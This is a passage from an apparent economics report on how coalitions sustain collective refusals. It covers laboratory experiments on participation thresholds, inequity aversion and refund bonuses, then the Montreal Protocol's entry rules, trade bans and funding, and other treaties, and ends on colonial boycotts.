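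Plaintiffs can ask a court to enforce a promise to reject unequal or contingent offers, but the members of a refusal coalition may have no court to turn to. They would need to back the promise with something a defector could not avoid losing, such as a deposit. The deposit would have to outweigh the outsider's offer, and somebody would have to detect that a member had accepted the offer.

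## Laboratory experiments on each device

Most of the models so far assume that members care only about their own payoffs and can work out what everyone else will do. Economists have tested some of the devices on people, usually students playing a simplified game for small sums. The subjects often depart from these models. Many turn down agreements that would have made them better off, because someone else would have gained more by staying out.

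### Voting on how many members to require

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested a minimum-participation clause on 72 subjects in groups of six. Each group stayed together for 20 rounds. In every round a subject could keep 10 units or contribute them to a project that benefited the whole group.

The group first voted on how many people had to join before an agreement took effect. Members had 60 seconds to vote and could see one another's provisional choices, and the number with the most votes won. They then had another 60 seconds to decide whether to join, with a running count of how many had joined and declined, so everyone knew when their own decision would determine whether the agreement took effect. If enough people joined, the joiners contributed and the others kept their units.

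In half the groups, every contribution was worth 4.5 units on average to each member, so the group did best if all six contributed. In the other half, contributions after the third were worth nothing, so the group did best if exactly three contributed.

| | All six needed | Only three needed |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the best number | 61.1% | 43.1% |
| Votes for requiring all six | 61.1% | 27.1% |
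| Rounds in which the group adopted the best number | 71.7% | 49.2% |
| Rounds in which a coalition of that size formed | Most | 23% |

The clause worked well when the group needed everyone. Groups usually chose to require all six members, and all six usually joined. They did better than groups in earlier experiments with similar payoffs but no clause. In one of those experiments, reported in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, few people joined a coalition whose members had to do everything in their joint interest.

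When a group of six needed only three contributors, an agreement formed in just over half of the rounds. In 18 percent of all rounds, all six people joined, although three of the contributions were wasted. In groups where everyone faced the same payoffs, a coalition of three gave each of its members 13.5 units and each outsider 23.5, while a coalition of six gave everyone 13.5. Expanding the coalition from three to six therefore left the three who joined 10 units worse off each and did not benefit the original members.

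Even when a group had voted to require three members, a coalition of three formed only about half the time. A subject whose decision would complete the coalition could get 13.5 by joining and 10 by declining, but many declined, including a few who had voted for the three-member rule. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that these few wanted a coalition of three to form without them.

The members may have been trying to teach the others to join in later rounds, which would make sense in a group that stays together. But people also blocked profitable coalitions in a later version of the experiment, where the groups changed from round to round and members had no lasting group to teach.

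McEvoy's *Not It* reports an experiment on opting out of voluntary coalitions, in which subjects were more likely to rush to opt out when free riders earned more. This fits the prediction that early movers decline and leave the burden to whoever moves last.

### Turning down a profitable agreement

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, found the same reluctance in an experiment that had no vote on the number of members. The 164 subjects played 20 rounds in groups of four and earned €23.90 on average. Each person received 20 points per round and decided how many to contribute. Each contributed point gave every group member 0.4 points in one treatment and 0.65 in the other.

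Of these subjects, 88 could also form an organisation that bound its members to contribute everything. Each person first said whether they wanted to join. Those who did then learned how many had said yes, and the organisation formed only if they all approved it. The organisation cost 2 points, which its members shared.

If people cared only about their own points, the organisation should have had three members in the first treatment and two in the second, the smallest numbers that could gain from it. Groups formed an organisation in 43 percent of rounds in the first treatment and 61 percent in the second, and about three-quarters of these organisations included all four people in the group. By the final rounds, between 70 and 100 percent of groups had an organisation.

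The payoffs in the first treatment show what people were turning down.

| Members of the organisation | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – |

Three people who went ahead without the fourth would each gain 3.3 points, while the fourth would gain 24. Kosfeld and colleagues explain the refusals with a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike being worse off than others. A person's satisfaction is their own payoff minus α times the average amount by which the other group members are ahead of them. When α is zero, the person cares only about their own payoff.

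In an organisation of three, the outsider is 20.7 points ahead of each member, or 6.9 points when averaged over the three other people in the group. A member therefore prefers no organisation if 6.9α is more than 3.3, that is, if α is above about 0.48. In McEvoy and colleagues' game with equal payoffs, the threshold is 0.58. Fehr and Schmidt estimated that at least 40 percent of people have an α above 0.5, so it is not surprising that many agreements requiring every participant's approval failed.

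### What resentment of free riders does to a refusal

The same model changes the results for the ten-member refusal. Someone who accepts the outsider's terms gets 4.5 more than each person who refuses. If *s* people refuse, each of them gets *s*, minus 0.5α for every person who accepts. They want to continue only if the result is more than the 4.5 that everyone would get if all accepted.

| α, if everyone has the same | Smallest group willing to refuse |
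|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 |

Resentment can therefore make a coalition larger. If everybody has an α of 1 and one member leaves a group of seven, the other six would rather give up than continue with four free riders. So each of the seven is pivotal, and the threat to end the refusal if anyone leaves is credible. Members who cared only about their own payoffs would carry on with six.

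This helps only to a limited extent. Under a clause that requires all ten to take part, the other nine give up out of resentment of a single free rider only if α is above 9.

Resentment could also break up the coalition of five, which should in theory form without any device. Its members get 5 each while the other five people get 9.5, so anyone with an α above 0.2 would rather abandon the refusal. If a few people are indifferent to inequality and the rest resent it, the group may be unable to agree on any coalition size.

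Neither experiment let members punish people who stayed out. Someone who objected to a free rider could only block the agreement, which reduced everyone's earnings, including their own. A trade penalty would give them another option. In Kosfeld and colleagues' first treatment, an outsider earns 44 points when the other three organise and would earn 31.5 by joining, so a penalty of more than 12.5 points would make joining more profitable.

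### Groups of eight and twelve

The success of the four-person groups does not carry over to larger ones. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, adapted the same game for groups of four, eight and twelve, keeping the material incentives to form an institution constant. Institutions almost never formed in the groups of eight or twelve.

The need for unanimous approval probably explains part of this. If each person independently has a 90 percent chance of approving an agreement, all members of a four-person group will approve it 66 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for a twelve-person group. Since 28 percent is still far from almost never, people in larger groups may also be less willing to take part if they expect someone else to stay out or object.

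*Public-Goods Games with Endogenous Institution-Formation* compares a unanimity rule with a plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins. Contributions were about the same under both rules, because people approved proposed institutions more often under plurality but proposed them less often. Coalitions of all members were unlikely when groups were large.

These results are discouraging for a coalition that needs everyone to sign. A group of eight is small compared with the workforce of a medium-sized firm or the users of a large website. A large refusal could start with many small groups whose members know one another, but each group would need to be confident that the others would keep refusing.

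### Fines for members who keep their contributions

In Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment, members of an organisation could not break its rules because the software automatically contributed all 20 of each member's points. The researchers therefore ran a control treatment in which members could hold back points but faced an effective punishment if they did. People took longer to learn this more complicated game, but the results did not otherwise differ significantly.

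The punishment works much like a forfeitable deposit. In the underlying model, a member who holds back points is fined the same number. In the first treatment, someone who keeps all 20 points gives up the 8 that contributing them would have returned, so without the fine they would gain 12. The 20-point fine turns this gain into a loss of 8.

The comparison suggests that people don't avoid an organisation just because it backs its promises with a penalty rather than automatic contributions. It is weaker evidence about whether they would hand over their own money in advance. The control treatment also had no outsider who could offer compensation for the fine. In the model, an outsider would have to add only slightly more than 8 points to make breaking the rules worthwhile.

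### Refund bonuses

A refund bonus should help people who would like to join but expect too few others to join. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested this on 280 students in groups of ten. Each group had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. If the group succeeded, every member received a private value between 20 and 100, whether or not they had contributed. Their total averaged 600 and was always well above 300, so every project was worth funding.

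Members could pledge money as often as they liked and could see the others' pledges immediately, but they could not withdraw their own. If the group missed the target, everyone got their money back. In two treatments they also received a 20 percent bonus, either on everything they had pledged or only on what they had pledged in the first minute.

| | No bonus | Bonus on all pledges | Bonus on early pledges |
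|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall of failed projects | 86.2 | 29.0 | 49.8 |
| Projects that one more person could profitably complete | 65.3% | 93.6% | 89.1% |
| Median time at which they reached that point | 88 seconds | 110 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Average bonus cost per project | – | 21.4 | 12.8 |

The bonus on early pledges increased the success rate by slightly more than half, and the bonus on all pledges increased it by almost two-fifths. The difference between the two was not statistically significant.

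The shortfalls support Tabarrok's view that pessimism causes many failures. Projects without a bonus tended to fail by a wide margin, and about 22 percent of people contributed nothing to them, compared with only about 8 percent in failed projects with a bonus. When there was no bonus and early pledges were slow, people became less likely to contribute later.

Even with bonuses, once a project was close enough to the target for one person to complete it profitably, subjects tended to wait for someone else to do so. When the bonus applied to all pledges, half of the projects that reached this point did so in about the last ten seconds, which left little time to coordinate. Paying the bonus only for early pledges made the waiting start earlier, which left more time to resolve it. Success rates still fell by about 0.9 percentage points per round as subjects gained experience, partly because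 they increasingly waited until the final seconds.

The bonus itself may not account for all of the improvement. Every group had two projects open at once, with different bonus rules, so a project with no bonus always competed with one that offered a bonus. People might have moved money from one to the other. Cason and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics of the competing project and found that most of these made no significant difference.

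The size of the bonus also matters. Cason and colleagues tested five other versions with four groups each, and success rates ranged from 48 to 63 percent. A 10 percent bonus on early pledges produced a success rate of only 49 percent. The most successful version paid a fixed bonus of 6 to anyone who had pledged at least 30.

### How far the bonus result extends

Other experiments mostly agree that bonuses help, though not under all conditions. *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets* (Liu, Li and Swallow, 2020) reports an experiment of 15 rounds with 222 subjects in groups of five to seven, who earned about $24 on average. A group could fund up to six units of a public good. If it failed to fund a unit covered by the scheme, anyone who had pledged at least the minimum towards that unit received a payment equal to the minimum.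 This bonus, much more generous than 20 percent, significantly increased the chance that the group would provide the good.

Liu and colleagues noted that an earlier experiment with refund bonuses had found gains only in certain environments and periods. Cason and Zubrickas later found that bonuses substantially increased success when people could support several projects. The benefit may therefore depend on how hard it is for people to coordinate without a bonus.

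The evidence on refunds alone is also mixed. Refunds had only a slight effect in the laboratory game *No Refund, No Problem*. But *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002), a field experiment with 3,000 households, found that people gave more when a university campaign promised to return donations if it fell short. They also gave more when told that the campaign already had some of the money.

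In theory, the organiser of a dominant assurance contract never pays the bonus. In Cason and colleagues' main treatments, the organiser paid it on 33 to 40 percent of projects. An organiser could recover this cost by setting the target slightly above what the project needs. If the target were 300 and the true cost 273, the organiser would make 16.4 per project with a bonus on early pledges and 15.4 with no bonus, but only 3.1 with a bonus on all pledges.

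A refusal coalition can't finance bonuses this way because its members abstain rather than contribute money, so it would need a sponsor or a joining fee. Cason and colleagues' experiment also doesn't test whether people keep a promise after the contract succeeds, because the computer collected the pledges as soon as the two minutes ended.

### A buyer who offers the bonus

An outsider can offer the same bonus to people who stop refusing. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* describes a 2026 experiment by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas in which sales to a buyer went through only if enough owners agreed, as might happen when a buyer assembles a large site from separate plots. Owners who held out could earn more than those who sold. In one version, owners who agreed to sell received a bonus if too few others agreed.

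Suppose three owners each have a plot they value at 10, and a buyer offers 14 per plot, provided that at least two of them sell. If two sell, the third plot rises in value to 18. The buyer also promises a bonus of 1 to anyone who accepts if the sale fails.

| What the other two do | Payoff from accepting | Payoff from holding out |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accepts | 11 (10 without the bonus) | 10 |
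| One accepts | 14 | 10 |
| Both accept | 14 | 18 |

The bonus gives an owner who expects the other two to hold out a reason to accept, so a refusal by all three cannot last. Each owner would still like to be the only holdout after the other two have sold.

In the experiment, the bonus increased the number of sales by 35 percent by the second half of the sessions, and buyers reached the required number nearly twice as often. A modest increase in individual acceptances can greatly affect the outcome when several people have to accept at the same time.

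Unlike members of a refusal coalition, who lose when the refusal ends, these owners stood to gain from a sale. They refused to sell mainly because they could not agree on who should go first and who should profit from holding out. The experiment therefore confirms that a bonus can overcome people's reluctance to accept alone, but it does not establish that a bonus can lead people into an outcome they all want to avoid.

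Other experiments on land sales suggest that owners who could profit from selling seldom refuse for long. The rate of failed deals in these experiments averaged 9.8 percent and ranged from zero to 59.4 percent. In *Who's holding out?*, Winn and McCarter (2018) found that participants lost 18.8 percent of the available gains to delays and failed deals when the buyer had no alternative and could not force a sale. Much of the loss came from buyers offering too little rather than sellers holding out strategically.

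Winn and McCarter report that when the buyer could turn to another plot, even a less valuable one, delay fell by 35.7 percent, failures almost disappeared, and the total loss fell to 10.1 percent. Even a weak substitute for what a coalition withholds may therefore undermine its bargaining position. If stingy buyers account for much of the resistance in these experiments, a better-informed or more generous buyer would meet less of it.

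### Buyers who could talk to each other

Among the experiments, Landeo and Spier's 2009 test of exclusive contracts most closely resembles an outsider breaking a valuable refusal. One subject played a seller trying to sign up two buyers and keep a rival out of the market.

When the seller had to offer both buyers the same terms, letting the buyers have a non-binding talk beforehand made exclusion less common and forced the seller to make better offers. This supports the theory that an outsider profits when a group cannot coordinate, and that members can partly protect themselves by talking.

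The protection weakened when the seller could offer the buyers different terms, and exclusion became more common again. Sellers made divide-and-conquer offers more often when the buyers could talk. Secret offers made it harder for the seller to exclude the rival profitably, as the models of private contracting predict.

Two buyers can ask each other directly what they intend to do, and will soon know who broke an agreement. A coalition of thousands would find this much harder. It could appoint representatives, but the outsider could then concentrate its offers on those representatives or continue to approach members individually.

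### Small sums and short sessions

The amounts at stake in these experiments were small. Cason and colleagues paid one US dollar for every 50 experimental dollars, so a typical pledge of 30 was worth 60 cents and a 20 percent bonus on it 12 cents. Their subjects earned $26.25 on average, including a $5 participation fee. In Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment, someone who rejected a three-person organisation gave up at most about 20 euro cents that round in the first treatment and €1.10 in the second, where contributions were worth more.

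In Fehr and Schmidt's model, multiplying every payoff by a thousand doesn't change who rejects the agreement, because the gain from going ahead and the gap between members and free riders grow in the same proportion. But real people may be less willing to give up a month's wages than 20 cents to stop somebody else from free riding. If so, the experiments overstate how readily resentful members would carry out a threat to end a refusal, and an outsider would have less reason to fear that threat.

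Larger stakes could also change how well a bonus works. A bonus of 12 cents may be enough to sway someone who is almost indifferent in a decision about 60 cents. Someone who risks losing a job by joining a strike would need a bonus that compensates for that risk, which an organiser may be unable to afford.

The short sessions may matter even more. Most subjects made a decision in a minute or two, and the software then bound them to it until the end of the round. Members of a real refusal have to keep turning down offers. If ten people each have an independent 1 percent chance of accepting an offer, the chance that all ten hold out is about 90 percent. If the offer is repeated every week for a year, that chance falls to about 0.5 percent.

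## The treaty record: the Montreal Protocol and other agreements

The countries in the Montreal Protocol have been phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals since 1989, at some cost to large industries, although no world government forces them to. The treaty combines a participation threshold, bans on trade with non-members, and payments to poorer members. It is easier to show that the combination succeeded than to say how much each part contributed.

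The best-known of the chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics cleaning. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes how governments responded. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed them only to research and cooperation. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to cut five CFCs by half by 1998 and to freeze three halons, which are used to fight fires. Later meetings replaced these limits with full phase-outs. The deadline for CFCs was the end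 of 1995 in developed countries and 2010 in developing ones.

### The conditions for starting

The Montreal Protocol could enter into force on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986 (UN Environment Programme, *Article 16*).

The second condition gave the United States and the European Community each something close to a veto. The OECD lists 1986 figures for twenty countries and regions, which together consumed about 1.15 million tons, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. The United States accounted for 32 percent and the Community for 30 percent. If these twenty had been the only consumers, the two together would have fallen just short of two-thirds, and Japan's 12 percent would have taken them past it. Without the United States, nearly everyone else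 would have had to join, including China and the Soviet Union. The United States and the Community both ratified, and the treaty took effect on schedule.

A rule like this protects a country from having to act while its competitors wait, but it doesn't deter a member from leaving later. Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a party can give a year's notice of withdrawal once it has spent four years under the first CFC limits, and the others remain bound. This is also the default in international law under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which says that a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number that brought it into force. The Protocol therefore lacks the deterrent that the all-or-nothing clause provides in the ten-member example.

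The Protocol removes one advantage of waiting to join. A country that joins late must immediately meet the limits that then apply to the original members, unless it qualifies for the longer schedule for developing countries. It also cannot exempt itself from particular terms.

### Trade with countries that stayed out

The 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's start. Its export ban covered only developing-country members, but the amended version extends the ban to all members.

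| Trade with non-parties | What members agreed |
|---|---|
| Imports of the original CFCs and halons | Ban from January 1990 |
| Exports of the same chemicals | Ban from January 1993 |
| Imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators | List took effect in May 1992, with a year to impose the ban |
| Imports of products made with them but not containing them, such as electronics | No ban, after a decision in 1993 that it was not feasible |

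Members also promised to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals and not to give new subsidies for exporting the equipment. From 1993, a member that sold CFCs to a non-party had to count them as its own consumption, which gave exporters a reason to press their customers to join.

A non-party could escape the bans by meeting the treaty's limits and submitting data to prove it. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) reports that a committee of ten members assessed these claims. The penalty therefore fell on countries that kept using the chemicals, whether or not they had signed. In this report's ten-member example, the same rule would penalise those who accept the outsider's terms and spare anyone who refuses them without joining the coalition.

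Each new group of chemicals starts the process again, because a country that has not accepted the limits on a chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. In 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, but only 72 had ratified a 1992 amendment that covered several more substances. *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*, a chapter by the secretariat of the World Trade Organization, reports that the Protocol reached universal ratification in 2009 and its first four amendments in 2014. There were then no non-parties left for the trade bans to apply to, until the parties agreed in 2016 to an amendment limiting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that had replaced some of the earlier chemicals. Fifty parties had not yet ratified that amendment when the secretariat wrote the chapter, and its ban on trade with non-parties does not begin until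 2033.

### Paying poorer countries to join

The trade bans attracted few developing countries at first, even though the treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. Apart from Mexico, very few had joined by the time the parties met in London in June 1990. India and China, which together had nearly 40 percent of the world's population, had made clear that they would join only if they received enough financial help. India's consumption in 1986 was less than 1 percent of America's. But many millions of people in India and China would soon be able to afford refrigerators, and their demand could have cancelled out the cuts elsewhere.

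The London meeting agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the "agreed incremental costs", or extra costs, of complying with the treaty. Developed countries contribute in the proportions they use for the UN budget. They set an initial budget of $160 million for 1991–93 and added $80 million to cover India and China. The budget was $510 million for 1994–96 and $540 million for 1997–99. Developed and developing countries each have seven seats on the committee that approves spending. If the committee has to vote, a proposal needs a two-thirds majority in each group.

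China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, and India and South Korea joined in 1992. By September 1997, only 24 countries, with a combined population of about 120 million, had not joined. Membership became universal in 2009, when East Timor joined.

The payments were small relative to the reductions they funded. In 1997 the World Bank was managing projects worth $250 million that would eliminate over 50,000 tons of the chemicals, at a cost of less than $5 per kilogram. Governments also risked losing the money if they didn't comply. Victor reports one threat to cut off funding, made against Mauritania over missing data, and says it worked almost immediately. A member that expects further payments is similar to one that has paid a deposit, except that the money at risk comes from the other members.

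The OECD reports that compensation also encouraged some countries to rapidly acquire capacity to produce the chemicals that the treaty was trying to eliminate, so that they could claim more. Even so, *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that developing countries had a strong bargaining position and failed to exploit it. It also identifies the ten-year delay as a source of instability in the agreement.

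### Why countries joined

South Korea provides the best evidence for the trade bans. In 1990 its factories made 52 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used, up from 36 percent a year earlier, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of switching were much higher than the aid it could expect from the Fund. But Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and under the treaty the United States and Europe might refuse goods made with CFCs.

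Korea joined in 1992. The threat that apparently did most to persuade it was a restriction on goods made with CFCs but not containing them. The following year, the treaty's technical experts advised against such restrictions because finding traces of CFCs would be very expensive, and impossible in electronics. The parties dropped the idea, which they could not have carried out.

India and China are better evidence for the payments. A country with a large home market can make CFCs and sell them to its own people, so a ban on foreign trade costs it relatively little. The OECD concludes that the Fund brought these two countries in, and that the market outside the treaty was then so small that nearly everyone else had reason to join. In the trade-penalty models, growing membership also gives the remaining countries reason to join, but here the payments got membership past the tipping point.

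Compliance was also much cheaper than industry had predicted. American manufacturers had argued that no acceptable substitutes existed, and the country had more than $128 billion worth of equipment that relied on CFCs. Yet Texas Instruments saved over $300,000 a year after redesigning its production to reduce the need to clean circuit boards. Replacing CFCs with hydrocarbons in spray cans saved American consumers an estimated $165 million a year. But these savings were partly a result of the treaty. In 1986 the chemical company DuPont announced that alternatives could be on the market within five years if it had the right incentives, and the treaty's limits then helped to provide those incentives.

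Some rich countries would have cut their use of CFCs without the Protocol. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Protocol, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. They had a lot to gain. The OECD cites an estimate that, with no limits on the chemicals, the United States would have had about 6,500 more skin cancer cases per million people in 2100 than under the 1992 rules. The rate in the 1990s was about 2,000 per million. If countries gain this much from their own cuts, a treaty can attract many of them without changing their behaviour much, as the FAO text argued. This does not explain why India and China held out for money, or why Korea joined when its costs looked high.

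The four explanations therefore fit different countries. Rich countries had their own reasons to start, the Fund brought in countries that could have supplied themselves, and the trade bans put pressure on exporters. Cheap substitutes made it easier for all of them to comply.

### Statistical studies of ratification

Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, tested whether countries' decisions to ratify depended on one another. They rejected free riding as a motive for not ratifying and found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners. They concluded that most nations acted without regard for what the others did.

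This evidence favours explanations based on each country's own costs and benefits, and counts against a chain reaction in which each new member led its trading partners to join. It is not conclusive, because the bans covered only the chemicals and some products containing them. A country's largest trading partner might have sold it no CFCs and bought none of its refrigerators.

Ratification dates are hard to interpret too. If two countries join a month apart, one may have influenced the other, or both may have responded to cheaper substitutes. Wagner (2016) addressed this with a model in which governments decide in every period whether to join and the benefits of membership grow over time. In the model, other countries' decisions can speed up or delay ratification. Davies and Naughton (2006) studied a wider sample of 37 environmental treaties and 41 countries between 1980 and 1999. They found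 that countries close to each other cooperated more, and that both richer and poorer countries were more likely to take part when the rich industrial countries did.

Regional trade agreements can also affect participation in the Protocol. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, identified 44 that require members to control ozone-depleting chemicals or comply with the Protocol. Countries with more trade agreements ratified the Protocol's amendments sooner, especially if the agreements included such a requirement.

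The same study found that trade agreements without these requirements led countries to use more of the chemicals, although they stayed within the Protocol's limits. They could do so because, for most of the phase-out, countries had on average used less than the treaty allowed. The limit does not restrain a country that is already below it.

### Cheating and smuggling

The Protocol is much harder on non-parties than on members that break its terms. Its drafters wanted a cooperative procedure for handling violations because they feared that a country facing something like a trial would become defensive. In 1995, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine were about to miss their targets. Victor explains that an international environmental fund would pay for the necessary projects in the three hardest cases, Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, if the treaty's committee approved each country's plan.

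This approach keeps struggling countries in the treaty, and it probably reduced emissions more than expelling them would have. However, it can make joining and then cheating more attractive than staying out. Victor notes that some parties resisted a tougher procedure because they weren't sure they could comply themselves.

Firms and smugglers also traded CFCs illegally. Owners of old refrigerators and air conditioners in rich countries still wanted CFCs, which developing countries could legally produce. Recycled CFCs were also legal, so smugglers could label new ones as recycled. By 1997, illegal trade had reached an estimated 20,000 tons a year, roughly as much as Japan's legal consumption of CFCs and halons in 1994. The parties responded by requiring every member to license imports and exports.

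The buyers of smuggled CFCs resemble the outsider in the earlier models, because they paid people in member countries to supply what governments had agreed to withhold. The governments stayed in the treaty while some of their firms broke the refusal. A coalition of companies or unions could face the same difficulty, since people inside an organisation can break a promise it has made.

Violations continued after the final deadline. Lundberg and colleagues cite 2019 atmospheric research by Rigby and others as evidence that China had increased its production and use of CFC-11, which should have ended worldwide by 2010. Every country was a party by then, so trade bans on non-parties were no help, and the parties' own reports had not revealed the problem. In 2019 the parties encouraged one another to find and stop illegal production and to report its causes. Global CFC-11 emissions had already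 begun to fall again by then.

### Chemical weapons, waste and wildlife

Three other treaties restrict trade with non-parties, and all have attracted wide membership.

| Treaty | Rule for trade with non-parties | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Ban on the most dangerous chemicals, wider ban from 2000, end-use certificates for others | 193 parties by 2024 |
| Basel Convention on hazardous waste | Ban, unless a separate agreement sets equivalent standards | About 190 parties, without the United States |
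| CITES, on endangered species | Trade allowed with comparable permits | More than 180 parties |

de Anzizu (2023), in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, presents the Montreal, Basel and CITES rules as proof that such provisions attract members and discourage free riding. The brief comes from an environmental law group that wanted similar rules in a treaty on plastics. It shows that participation followed the restrictions, but not that the restrictions caused it.

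Members of CITES could trade with a non-party if that country issued documents similar to their own, so a country lost very little by staying out. Wildlife traders even used non-parties to make prohibited trade look legal, until members began to insist that a non-party register its authorities with the treaty's secretariat. CITES still became almost universal, so wide membership alone does not prove that a trade penalty worked.

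The Basel ban is stricter, but its exception benefits the most important non-party, the United States, which can trade waste with other rich countries under a separate agreement and so avoids much of the penalty for staying out. De Anzizu points out that nobody at the Basel secretariat checks whether such agreements meet the required standards.

The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts non-members' access to some chemicals that have ordinary industrial uses, which gives companies a reason to want their government to join. By 2024, only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were not parties. At least the first three have security concerns that matter much more to them than access to these chemicals. A penalty limited to the goods a treaty regulates may be too small to persuade the countries that members most want to include.

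### Counting members or naming them

Rules on when a treaty takes effect have had very different results.

| Treaty | Condition | Time from adoption to taking effect |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 ratifications and two-thirds of 1986 consumption | 15 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 ratifications and 55 percent of developed countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 7 years |
| Paris Agreement | 55 ratifications and 55 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions | 11 months |
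| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Ratification by all 44 states on a list | Not in force after 30 years |

The Kyoto Protocol named no essential members, but its emissions threshold made Russia one after the United States announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. The United States produced about 36 percent of the relevant emissions and Russia produced 17 percent. The other countries' 47 percent was too little to bring the treaty into force, so Russia could decide whether it took effect. Russia ratified in November 2004, six months after the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and many observers saw the two decisions as a bargain.

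No single country could have kept the Paris Agreement from taking effect. China accounted for about 20 percent of global emissions and the United States for about 18 percent, so even if both had stayed out, the other countries could have reached 62 percent, above the required 55 percent. The treaty was also easy to accept because each country chose its own target. When the United States left in 2020, the agreement remained in force for everyone else.

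At the other extreme, the test-ban treaty cannot take effect until it is ratified by all 44 listed states, which took part in the negotiations and possessed nuclear reactors. More than 170 countries have ratified it, but by the end of 2023, nine of the 44 were blocking it. India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification.

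A requirement that every state on a list ratify is likely to fail even when most of those states are willing. If each of 44 states independently had a 98 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify is only 41 percent. In the ten-member example, a rule requiring any eight people can still be met if two refuse. If the rule names the eight, each of them has a veto, because the other two cannot replace someone who declines.

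This risk can be worth accepting because a government may not want to give up testing unless a particular rival does too, which a minimum number of members would not guarantee. But a holdout with a veto has little reason to join if the others refrain from testing anyway. From 1999 to 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion. The other holdouts benefited from this restraint without ratifying. The delay still matters because the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it takes effect.

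### Objections under trade law

A ban on trade with non-parties seems to conflict with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. GATT requires each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to treat similar goods from all other members equally, and it generally prohibits import and export bans. A country that belongs to the WTO but not to an environmental treaty could therefore challenge that treaty's trade ban.

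GATT's exceptions allow a government to restrict trade when this is necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. A government may also restrict trade to conserve exhaustible natural resources if it restricts production or consumption at home too. Neither kind of restriction may discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably, or serve as disguised protection for domestic industry.

The Montreal Protocol has a strong case under these rules. Its members restrict their own use of the chemicals and rely on scientific assessments, and countries that stay out but comply with the controls are exempt from the bans. A GATT panel might still ask whether a measure less harmful to trade would have been enough. By 1997 no country had challenged the bans under GATT, and the OECD thought a challenge unlikely because so many governments had accepted the treaty. A smaller coalition would have more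 non-parties able to complain and less international support for its position.

These arguments would help Nordhaus's climate club much less, because its tariff would cover all goods from non-members. A tariff on shoes would be hard to justify as protecting the atmosphere, particularly if the exporter's own emissions were low. Bans on the harmful product itself are the easiest to defend, but targeting only that product limits the pressure they can exert.

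### Why the successful treaties may mislead

Weak treaties are the easiest to join, so high participation and good compliance may only mean that a treaty required little. More demanding proposals may never reach signing, so a list of ratified treaties leaves out many cases in which a device would have failed.

Negotiators also choose devices to suit the problem. They are more likely to agree on trade bans when they expect the bans to work, and to require that particular countries join before a treaty takes effect when governments distrust particular rivals. Comparing the outcomes of the Montreal Protocol and the test-ban treaty cannot show how much their different entry-into-force rules mattered, because the first covers chemicals with cheap substitutes and the second covers nuclear weapons.

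Universal membership makes the comparison even harder, because no country remains outside the treaty to show what members would have done without it. The payments in the Montreal case also went mostly in the opposite direction from those in the models of an outsider, since the Fund paid governments to join the refusal.

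## Boycotts, strikes and pledges: the record of private agreements to refuse

Private groups that organise a strike or boycott lack many of the means governments have to enforce a treaty, such as customs officers who can stop forbidden goods at the border. Two boycotts in Britain's American colonies show how far merchants and consumers could get without such help.

### Boston's conditional agreement

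In 1767 Parliament taxed tea, glass, paper and paint imported into the colonies. The following March, Boston's merchants agreed to import almost nothing from Britain for a year, provided that merchants in New York and Philadelphia did the same. They feared that if they acted alone, their customers would buy from those two ports instead. New York's merchants followed in April with an agreement that would lapse unless Philadelphia joined by 14 June. Philadelphia's merchants were suffering less from the slump in trade and let the date pass. The plan collapsed because, like the test-ban treaty, it could take effect only if every essential member it named joined.

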